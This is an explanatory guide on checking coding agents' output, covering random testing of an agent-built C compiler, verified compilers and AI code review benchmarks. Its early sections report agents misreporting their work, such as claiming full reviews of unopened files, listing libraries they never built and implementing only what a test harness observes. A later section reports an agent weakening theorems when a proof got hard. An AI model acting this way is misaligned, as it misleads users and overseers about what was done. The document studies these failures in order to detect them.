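They think the agents' notes support the first reading. For example, one GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". They see signs of the second reading in the closing messages, where agents claimed to have built complete libraries but had not, apparently without realising it.

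Neither the closing message nor notes about the tests can settle whether an agent knowingly cut corners. An agent that had done so could write the same closing message. Notes about the tests are also a poor guide, because one Claude agent planned to work out "the minimum implementation needed" from what the tests expected, and its demo still used the library for all four features. A simple follow-up would be to give the finished code to a fresh run of the same agent and ask whether the demo uses the library. If the agent usually answers correctly, it can tell the difference when asked, so lack of competence becomes a less likely explanation, though it could still have been careless the first time.

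The software is equally incomplete whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. The difference matters more for preventing the fault, because clearer instructions may help in the first case but do little in the second.

### What agents report about their own work

The closing messages in this study suggest that an evaluator can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. The agent that built no library listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among its achievements. Another listed "selection/sort/sizing services", which existed, but its demo used none of them.

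*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents report work they didn't do. Each task in its benchmark, OverclaimBench, is to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief explaining what the review covered. The five collections range from the 100 files of a billing program to 519 planning documents. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

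The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's commands returned even one line that appears only in that file. This count comes directly from the trajectory, so it doesn't require guessing what the agent intended. A language model then compared the count with the agent's closing message and written brief, and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted that it had not opened every file, or failed to mention this.

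Agents left some files unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 52.8% of those runs they claimed a complete review anyway, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the unopened files. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Some reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program, but it had opened only 136 of them.

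Each collection also contained one to four seeded faults, defects that researchers plant to measure how many a method finds. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the faults, against 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), though their reports did warn the reader. Their higher miss rate is probably in part because many of them reviewed the proofs, where the faults were hard to spot. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so the differences between groups may partly reflect which tasks they came from.

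A second experiment had six of the models hand part of the reading to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) in some runs and work alone in others. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of seeded faults that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues stress this rise, but a user would also care that misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%, because so many more reviews were complete.

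None of these rates applies to coding agents in general. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. They developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. The two studies are compatible, because the 2% covers only severe cases and many ordinary sessions probably give an agent little to misreport.

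The judge of such reports can also be wrong. Smyth and colleagues had their language model judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its verdicts were correct. Human judges make mistakes too, as *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) shows in its comparison of agents' closing messages with hidden test results. Its author re-read 15 messages flagged as false claims of completion and decided that two had been wrongly flagged. One of the two began by stating that the requested functions were not implemented, yet the author had confirmed the flag on the first reading and caught the mistake only later.

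### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often support their reports with tests they wrote themselves. In Ma and colleagues' runs without access, every agent wrote tests, but every library still failed at least 33 of the hidden tests. One possible remedy is to ask agents to use a better testing method, which the programmer Dan Luu (2026) tried on a large scale in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*

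The task was to write a Rust program for Zstandard, a file-compression format. Luu had used the task before, giving agents the format's published specification and its list of corrections. This time the agents were also split into groups, 26 of which each received a different prompt. One prompt added no instructions about testing, one said "Make no mistakes", and most of the others named a testing method or a tool for proving things about programs. Four more groups had a "skill", a file of longer instructions that an agent can open. OpenAI's Codex agent, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model, attempted the task 80 times in each group at each of two effort settings, about 4,800 times in all. Luu compared the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

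No prompt did much better than the rest, and agents with no extra instructions did well above average. Agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing each test before the code it checks, did worse than average even though they wrote twice as many tests. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. For instance, agents told to "make no mistakes" did slightly better than agents with no extra instructions, but both groups behaved the same way.

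The agents' tests show why the prompts helped so little. A Zstandard program has to read some data in the reverse of the order it was written. Agents often forgot the reversal, then tested their programs on data that is the same in both directions, so the tests passed. Another part of the format splits data into four streams, and many agents tested it with four identical streams, so their tests couldn't detect whether a program mixed the streams up.

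A third mistake involved a calculation that combines two bytes into one number and adds 32,512. Many agents used a bitwise "or" instead of addition. The two operations give the same answer whenever the second byte is 0, so a test with a small number passes. If the first byte is 0 and the second is 1, the combined number is 256 and the correct answer is 32,768, but the faulty code returns 32,512. Agents with access to a mathematical solver proved facts about this calculation and still wrote it incorrectly.

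Agents also tended to follow an instruction in name only. When Luu asked for fuzzing (running a program on random inputs), they mostly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once as invalid. They generated random data with the right structure in only 10 of 160 runs, and half of those runs found real bugs. Of the 160 runs told to use differential testing, 135 did something that fits the description, but none produced two full programs to compare. Agents that did write something twice tended to put the same bug in both versions. In another group, 151 of 160 agents reported a problem after auditing their own code and changed something as a result, but on average the group did about as well as the one with no instructions.

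The agents rarely used the methods properly, so the results don't show that the methods are ineffective. The evidence also comes mostly from one model and one task, although Luu got similar results from 40 runs per prompt on an email protocol. Agents scored highest with a short skill that Luu wrote, which told them to list likely mistakes and choose inputs on which those mistakes would change the result. They largely ignored its advice to check risky parts independently, so it isn't clear how much the skill contributed to the score. An evaluator can learn more from the inputs and expected answers in an agent's tests than from the number of tests or the name of the method.

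### Checks to copy

1. Before the run, write down what the agent has to deliver and how people will use it. Afterwards, install the product in an empty project, away from everything else the agent made. A missing library or package file will show up before any test runs.

2. Where possible, grade the product through a demo that the evaluator wrote. Then replace the product with an empty version that has the same function names, and run the tests again. Any test that still passes isn't testing the product. This would probably have exposed the demo that supplied its own keyboard navigation.

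3. If the tests have to run on the agent's demo, disable the product's features one at a time. Record which tests pass before and after each change, and include a feature that the demo is known to use. If disabling a feature changes nothing, look for a second copy in the demo and disable that too.

4. Check the closing message against the trajectory. For each file that the agent says it read and each test that it says passed, find the command and its output. Words such as "covered" and "compiled" need particular care, because they can be true of files that the agent never opened. A second person should re-read every message that looks false.

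5. Plant a few defects in the finished program and run the agent's own tests. Good choices are mistakes that the specification makes easy, such as reversing an order or swapping two inputs. Compare the expected answers with the specification as well, since an agent may have copied them from its own program's output.

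## Look for defects outside the tests: random testing of a C compiler built by Claude agents

The checks so far rely on tests that a person or an agent devised, so they miss a defect if nobody thought of an input that triggers it. In random testing, or fuzzing, software generates the inputs, often hundreds of thousands of them. A C compiler that Claude agents wrote in early 2026 is a good example for learning the method, because it passed almost all of its fixed tests and several people then looked for defects in other ways. It is only one program, so it can't show how well agents do in general.

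### How the agents built the compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Most operating systems are written in C. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how sixteen agents using Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler. The agents worked in parallel for two weeks, without internet access, and wrote about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. People usually call the compiler CCC, for Claude's C Compiler.

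Carlini reported that CCC could build a working Linux for three processor families, along with large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But on ordinary PC processors, it had to call GCC, a widely used C compiler, to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux. The programs CCC built ran more slowly than those GCC built with all its optimisations turned off. By the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked before.

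The agents worked without supervision, but Carlini spent most of his effort on their tests and working environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed the agents making a new kind of mistake. When the agents began to break old features, he added regression checks, which run the existing tests on every change.

Building Linux is one huge task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. So Carlini wrote a script that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If Linux then worked, CCC had compiled its share correctly. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of CCC's files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

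The agents therefore had the test suites while they worked, so the 99% isn't a score on hidden tests. They also had a trusted compiler to compare theirs with, which most projects lack.

Lattner (2026), who helped build the rival compiler Clang, reviewed CCC's code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called CCC a competent textbook implementation, but thought that some design choices were aimed at passing tests. He concluded that it wouldn't work well beyond its test suite. Random testing is a way to check that prediction.

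### Random inputs and a second program

Random inputs work well with differential testing. For the calendar program, a script can pick a random month and year, with years from 1 to 9999, run both the agent's program and a trusted one on them, and report any difference in their output.

If the agent's program treats every fourth year as a leap year, the two programs give different answers for 75 of the 119,988 possible inputs (February in the years 100, 200, 300, 500 and so on). That is about one input in 1,600, so 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly expose the fault. But a script that enters only numbers would never reveal that a program can't read month names.

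To test a compiler, the script needs whole programs as inputs. Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs. A Csmith program does a long series of arbitrary calculations and then prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables. The tester compiles the program with two or more compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares the checksums. If one of three compilers gives a different checksum from the other two, that compiler is probably wrong.

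In three years of such tests, Yang, Chen and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently gave wrong results on others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1, stored as a signed number, is greater than 255, stored as an unsigned one. The compiled function returned true.

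Differential testing misses a bug that all the compilers share. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports that this very rarely happens with independently written compilers. Software written by an agent may be less independent. Lattner believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of GCC and LLVM (which includes Clang) into Rust. If CCC inherited a bug from GCC, comparing CCC only with GCC would not reveal it.

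### Programs with only one right answer

The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined. For example, if a program adds 1 to the largest number that a signed variable can hold, the compiler may do anything. So if two compilers give different results for such a program, neither necessarily has a defect. The 1999 version of the standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as different orders for evaluating a function's arguments.

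A useful generator has to avoid all of these or make sure they don't affect the answer. Csmith puts risky calculations inside small functions that check for overflow first. Livinskii and colleagues thought that so many checks would hide the patterns a compiler's optimiser looks for, making optimiser bugs harder to trigger. YARPGen instead tracks every variable's value as it writes the program, and if an addition would overflow, it writes a subtraction.

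### Shrinking a failing program

A random program that exposes a bug may be too long for anyone to see what went wrong. A tool called a reducer deletes part of the program, compiles what is left with both compilers, runs the two results, and keeps the deletion if their output still differs. It repeats this until it can't remove anything more. Carlini used a related technique to find pairs of Linux files that failed together but worked separately.

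One of the programs that made CCC fail was reduced to ten short lines. It divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1,119,164,001, the result rounded down. The first number is too large for C's ordinary signed integer type, which has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. One of the bugs later found in CCC was a division shortcut that assumed such numbers would fit in that type.

Reducing a test program can create a false alarm. If the reducer deletes the line that initialises a variable, the program may read the variable before it has a value, which is undefined behaviour. The compilers' outputs may still differ, so the reducer keeps the deletion, but the difference is no longer evidence of a compiler bug. To prevent this, Livinskii and colleagues run tools during reduction that detect undefined behaviour.

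### Eleven fixes

John Regehr (2026), whose research group made Csmith and YARPGen, became interested in CCC after seeing test results on the project's GitHub page. CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, meaning the compiled programs ran but did the wrong thing.

These rates are compatible with a 99% pass rate because the two kinds of test are very different. A test in a compiler suite is usually short and checks one feature. A random program is long and combines features in ways that people rarely do, so it has many more chances to fail. Yang and colleagues argue that fixed suites are inadequate for this reason. Ordinary code also differs from random programs, so we can't conclude that CCC would miscompile 14% of the programs people write.

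Regehr ran YARPGen and CCC in a loop. Each time CCC miscompiled a program, he shrank it, gave it to OpenAI's Codex agent and asked for a fix and a regression test. Codex could compare CCC with GCC and LLVM but got no other guidance. After 11 fixes, Regehr left YARPGen running overnight, and CCC compiled about 200,000 programs without a detected error. He then did the same with Csmith, and about 200,000 more programs revealed no errors.

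Judging by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs involved the size or sign of integers. A computer stores −1 in 32 bits as 32 ones. To copy it into a 64-bit variable, the compiled code has to fill the extra 32 bits with ones. If it fills them with zeros, as it should for an unsigned number, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. Regehr compares the bugs to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

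If the agents had built CCC narrowly around its tests, we would expect each repair to uncover more failures. Regehr thought this could easily have happened, but 11 fixes were enough for the parts of C that the two generators use. Within those parts, the result is evidence against Lattner's prediction. The generators also wrote new programs each night, so Codex can't have succeeded just by tailoring its fixes to the failures it had seen.

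The fixes seem to work, but Regehr didn't study them and doesn't know whether they are good in any other sense. The nights when random testing found no bugs don't show that CCC is as reliable as GCC, because most of the bugs that random testers find in mature compilers are in the optimiser, and CCC barely optimises.

Codex went badly wrong once, when it tried to fix a program that the reducer had left with undefined behaviour. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. In a fully automatic setup, an agent might have changed correct code to satisfy a meaningless test.

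### What the failure rates mean

A sample of 101 programs gives only a rough estimate. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a proportion, puts the 95% confidence interval for the first failure rate at about 8% to 22% with Csmith and 2% to 11% with YARPGen.

Neither rate measures how many defects CCC had, because a single defect can make many programs fail. Livinskii and colleagues observed that some bugs appear far more often than others. One might affect 1% of random programs, another 0.01% and another 0.0001%.

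Suppose a compiler has three defects, which affect 10%, 1% and 0.01% of programs, so about 11% of programs fail. Fixing the most common defect cuts the failure rate to about 1% but leaves the other two. Before that fix, the most common defect causes about nine in ten of the failures a tester looks at, which makes the rarest defect very hard to find. Testers therefore fix common defects first, or use software to group failures that seem to have the same cause.

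CCC failed on more of the Csmith programs than of the YARPGen programs, but Csmith did not necessarily expose more defects. All 11 fixes came from YARPGen failures, and after those fixes Csmith found nothing. The number of fixes is only an approximate count of defects, because two fixes corrected the same step in the same file and could be counted as one.

A compiler that passes every random test may still have defects. Let *p* be the share of a generator's programs that would fail. The chance that *n* independent programs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

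For 200,000 programs, the limit is 3/200,000, or about one program in 67,000. A defect that affects one program in a million could easily remain, since there is an 82% chance that none of the 200,000 programs would expose it.

The limit applies only to programs the generator can produce, in the proportions it produces them. The published version of YARPGen doesn't generate function calls or pointer arithmetic, and the 2011 version of Csmith left out strings, recursion and floating-point numbers. A compiler could mishandle a feature the generator leaves out and still pass every test, however long the tests ran.

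Livinskii and colleagues make the same point about mature compilers. A generator eventually stops finding bugs, even though bugs remain in parts of the compiler that its programs can't reach. After Csmith had nearly stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more. Their own generator, YARPGen, found more than 220 in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler.

### Programs that a compiler should reject

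Csmith and YARPGen write only valid programs, but a compiler also has to reject invalid ones. Programmers rely on it to catch their mistakes.

Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) tested this in an updated version of *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*. Their tool, FANDANGO-RS, takes a grammar, which describes how the parts of a program fit together, and a list of rules, such as "declare a variable before using it". It writes random programs, then repeatedly changes and recombines them, favouring those that come closest to following the rules. Because it measures how close each program is to being valid, it can also produce programs that are almost valid.

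The researchers ran CCC and GCC on such programs for one minute and found two notable differences. CCC accepted a program that declared the same variable twice in the same place, and silently ignored the second declaration. It also accepted a program that initialised a global variable from another variable. C forbids both, and GCC rejected both programs.

FANDANGO-RS used a much smaller part of C than Csmith does, with no conditional statements, arrays or pointers. Yet in a minute it found defects that Csmith and YARPGen would have missed even with a billion programs each, because those tools generate valid programs and only invalid ones trigger these defects. The rule-of-three limit was correct, but it didn't cover these defects.

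Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a blog post by an experienced compiler writer, describes the same weakness. The author tested CCC on unusual examples from a book about the C standard. CCC handled many difficult features but failed to reject several kinds of invalid code, including arithmetic that treated a whole record as a number. The author attributes this to models being trained on published code, which nearly always compiles and so provides few examples of code that a compiler should reject.

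The tests may also be to blame. An agent whose task is to build Linux gets no credit for making its compiler reject invalid code, and Carlini's account doesn't mention any tests that required the compiler to do so.

The blog post also describes an optimisation meant to avoid repeating the same calculation. CCC contains code for it, but the author looked at the machine code from a few examples and found that the optimisation hadn't happened. Differential testing can't detect this because the compiled program still prints the right answer. A tester would have to inspect the machine code or measure its speed.

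Before starting a random test, it therefore helps to go through the request and list what the generated programs can't test. For CCC, that list would include error messages, speed and several language features, each of which needs its own test.

### What a proof can exclude

Even a perfect generator can't try every C program. Formal verification instead uses a proof that covers every input. Somebody writes an exact statement of what the software should do and proves that the software does it, and a computer checks each step. If the statement is right and the checker works, the proof rules out every defect that would make the software violate the statement.

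*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler of this kind that Claude Code built in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The compiler, Axon, compiles a small language based on Fortran. Claude Code wrote it in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, and about 31,000 of its 38,000 lines are theorems with their proofs. Rinard didn't read the verified code.

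The main theorems state that a compiled program does only what the original program could do. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them, because it would never produce a compiled program. Another theorem rules this out by guaranteeing that Axon produces output for every well-formed program.

Each time one of Axon's optimisations changes a program, it must also produce a certificate, an argument that the new version behaves like the old one. Axon discards the change if a checker rejects the certificate. The agent proved that the checker is correct, but not the optimisations themselves. A faulty optimisation can therefore leave a program slower than it should be, but can't make it wrong.

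One optimisation sometimes put two values in the same register, a storage slot inside the processor. One value would have overwritten another that the program still needed, so the checker rejected the change. The main proofs also exposed some rare mistakes, including one where Axon generated no code for copying a fractional number from memory into a register.

The proofs, however, assume that a description of the source language (about 200 lines) and a model of the processor (about 500 lines) are correct. They also don't cover the parser, which reads a program's text, or the printer, which writes out the final instructions. Rinard looked over these parts but didn't check them rigorously.

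One bug in Axon was that it stored values in register x18, which Apple's macOS reserves for itself. A proof could easily have succeeded despite this bug, because the processor model describes the hardware but not the operating system's rules. Rinard found the bug by comparing the output of a test program with that of a reference version.

### Random tests of the unproven parts

A later paper, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026), used random tests to look for defects in those parts. One test generated short sequences of processor instructions and compared the model's result for each with the result on a real processor. Of 8,200 sequences, 82% exposed a defect. After a coding agent made five repairs, 4,600 new sequences exposed no defects. By the rule of three, the remaining failure rate is probably below 0.07%.

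Another test generated programs in Axon's internal form, printed them as text and had the parser read them back. All 13.77 million programs failed because the printer declared variables in a way that the parser didn't accept. This mistake affected the first line of every program, so it hid three others until it was fixed. After all four were fixed, 18 million new programs passed.

| Software and test | Programs that failed at first | Repairs | Later programs without a failure |
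|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, Csmith | 14 of 101 | 11 in all, from YARPGen failures | about 200,000 |
| CCC, YARPGen | 5 of 101 | 11 in all, from YARPGen failures | about 200,000 |
| Axon, processor model and printer | 6,760 of 8,200 | 5 | 4,600 |
| Axon, printing and parsing | all 13.77 million | 4 | about 18 million |

The tests of Axon and CCC measured different things, so the table doesn't show that Axon was much worse. Most people would never give Axon a random sequence of instructions or a program that its own printer had written, and Axon had compiled 24 benchmark programs correctly before these tests. The CCC tests, by contrast, used complete C programs and found errors in the compiler's central job.

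Rinard also wanted to know whether the agent had tailored Axon to those 24 benchmarks. Like Regehr, he found that a few repairs were enough for new random programs to pass, and he took this as evidence that the agent had not. The evidence would be stronger if somebody else had written the tests. Coding agents wrote Axon, the test generators and the repairs, so a feature they overlooked in one could be missing from all three.

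Changing the generator also helped in tests of the optimisations. Four hours of testing with one kind of random program produced no new certificate rejections, but a version of the generator that shuffled the variables in those programs then led to one.

### The software beneath a proof

Testing has also found bugs in the unverified parts of other verified software. Yang and colleagues found such bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten agents wrote and verified. In 105 million executions, an agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run.

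The proof checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Proofs still have value, since random tests of lean-zip's verified code found so little, but whether "proved correct" code is correct depends on more than the proof, including the checker.

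Anyone who receives verified software from an agent should spend most of their time on the theorem. When Rinard's agent got stuck on a difficult proof, it sometimes weakened the conclusion, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished. A proof checker can confirm that a weaker theorem is true, but only a reader who knows what the software is for can tell that it is not the one they wanted.

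### Software with no trusted reference

Testers can compare a new C compiler with good existing ones, but much of the software that people request from agents is new, so there is no second program that does the same job. Testers can still use property-based testing, in which they state a rule that every correct output must follow, and a tool generates random inputs to look for one whose output breaks the rule.

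One rule for a compression program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. The lean-zip agents proved this for all data smaller than a gigabyte, and a tester could check it on random files without a proof. But a program that only copies its input would also pass, as would one that writes the bytes in the wrong order and reads them back in the same wrong order, even though no other program could open its files. The tester needs further rules, for example that a file of a million identical letters must become much smaller.

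Metamorphic testing uses rules about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. To test a compiler this way, a tester runs a program on some input and notes which parts of its code never run. Deleting those parts shouldn't change what the program prints for that input. If the output changes, the tester has found a compiler bug without needing a second compiler. Methods like this were among those that found more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had nearly stopped finding them. Rinard also used a metamorphic method on Axon, where it caused no new certificate rejections.

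A rule can be true and still fail to expose the defect. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so February 2100 and February 2500 must have the same number of days. The program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes this check because it wrongly gives 29 for both. A better rule is that any 400 consecutive years contain 146,097 days, which the faulty program fails because it gives 146,100.

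To choose between such rules, a tester can again use seeded faults and see which rules expose them.

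## Use reviewers, code scanners and repair histories, and estimate what they miss

Random tests won't reveal a password written into the code, or a function so tangled that the next programmer is likely to break it. To find such problems, somebody has to read the code, scan it with software, or wait to see what people repair later. All three methods miss defects and raise false alarms.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

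On GitHub, a person or an agent proposes a change to a project in a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with test results from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a patch or asked for changes and gave their main reason.

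Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years ago. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

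The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, but it could be from 43% to 63% if the true baseline is within that interval. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old patches, which would make the baseline too high.

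A rejected patch isn't always defective. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so they are false passes by any standard. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is a defect only if the request included those conventions. The rate at which reviewers rejected human patches suggests how often they object to acceptable work, though some of those objections may have been right.

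METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that reject correct work, but it looked at tasks that OpenAI's model often failed. METR's sample is also small enough that one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

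The agents got one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

### Which bugs people catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half only afterwards. The researchers traced each bug in the second half from its repair to the earlier pull request that had last changed the repaired lines. When they checked 40 bugs by hand, 37 were real and possible to detect in review.

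The share of all bugs that reviewers catch must be below half, because the even split counts only bugs that someone has noticed. People were better than AI reviewers at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at noticing severe bugs and bugs that make a program unreliable.

Reviewers may also be reading code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects on GitHub. By June 2026, the count had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for other pull requests, even though about 80% of the latter still got a formal review. Reviewers might write fewer comments because the code is better, but a researcher shouldn't treat an approval as strong evidence without knowing how closely the reviewer read the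 code.

### Review by language models

Researchers can test an AI reviewer by giving it an old pull request that introduced a known bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that asked its programmers whether they liked the comments could easily overestimate how many bugs the tool catches.

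Newer models do much better. On CRBugBench, a reviewer using Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on two large private code collections at one company, where more of the bugs depended on code outside the change.

Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of them. One task gave the code's intended behaviour in both its description and a code comment, and every model accepted the faulty line as correct. So it may help to hide the builder's explanations during a first review.

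Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. A comment that doesn't match the known bug may be wrong, or it may describe a real bug that isn't on the list. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) does report precision, the share of comments that its benchmark counted as correct. In one setup, Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, an average of about 23 each, of which fewer than two counted as correct. A tool that filtered out comments contradicted by the code had much higher precision but found fewer problems.

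Sion and April measured both rates for agents that write tests. They used 46 seeded faults in three small services to compare a builder's own tests with those of a verifier, a second agent that hadn't seen the builder's conversation. The verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more. One fault tied the check for duplicate payments to a login session instead of a user. The builder had written this part correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed the fault in every run.

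| Detector | Known defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist (Pereira and colleagues) | 8.1% | 22% of comments not useful |
| Claude Opus 5, first five comments (Yang and colleagues) | 71.9% | not measured |
| Claude Code, setup with the most comments (*OpenCodeReview*) | 28.9% | 92.8% of comments |
| Filtered reviewer with Claude Opus 4.6 (*OpenCodeReview*) | 20.0% | 66.1% of comments |
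| Builder's own tests (Sion and April) | 85.1% | 0.6% of tests |
| Verifier's tests (Sion and April) | 95.4% | 0.7% of tests |

The studies used different bugs and different definitions of a false alarm, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Even if few tests are wrong, a suite can block many correct programs, because a single failing test is enough to block one. In the verifier's case, 0.7% of tests wrongly rejected the reference solution, yet the full set would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. If a suite has 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%.

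*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether short programs met their requirements, and found that they rejected correct programs more often when the prompt was more elaborate. Reviewers also raise such false alarms because they lack knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, examined 1,995 false alarms from models reviewing another company's model, and in 136 of them the reviewer said that a tool or feature didn't exist.

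### Gaps that several reviewers share

AI reviewers are good at finding well-known mistakes. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted a leap-year fault like the one in the calendar program, and Claude found it in all five of its reviews.

AI reviewers found it harder to catch violations of rules that only specialists know. Zietsman had four of them review five functions, each of which broke a convention of a particular profession. One function checked medical records but failed to reject those whose main diagnosis was an external cause of injury. Each reviewer examined it five times and missed the bug every time. Another function calculated an aircraft's reserve fuel with the rules for jet and piston engines swapped. Claude said in all five reviews that the swapped values were correct, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. Adding a second model could therefore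 catch the fuel error but not the medical one.

In an earlier trial, comments in the code accidentally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could just compare the code with the comments. Zietsman removed the comments and ran the trial again. These experiments were small and deliberately hard, so they don't show how common such gaps are. But they suggest giving a reviewer the specification and asking a specialist whether it contains the rules that matter.

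Choosing a reviewer model from another company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the errors of two excellent reviewers may overlap more than those of two mediocre ones.

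### Code scanners

A code scanner flags suspicious code without running the program, a technique called static analysis. It works best for defects that look alike in every program, such as a password in the code or an outdated encryption method. It can't detect that the calendar program's leap-year rule is wrong, because a rule that treats every fourth year as a leap year is valid for some other purpose. It also won't detect that the program can't read month names.

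Scanners raise many false alarms because they analyse too little of the program at once. A scanner may warn that a value could be missing even though an earlier line rules that out. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as a filter for a company's warnings, and the best method judged 93% to 94% of them correctly. A filter like this saves people time, but it can't find defects that the scanner missed.

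One bad rule in a code scanner can ruin a comparison between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people, and scanned those written in three common languages. One rule looked for path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker use "../" in a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. The rule also flagged programs that harmlessly use "../" to load their own files from a neighbouring folder, which inflated the count for this class of defect about 150-fold. With this rule, the study would mostly have compared how often each agent's code loads its own files, but Kraishan noticed the problem during development and restricted the rule to code that opens files.

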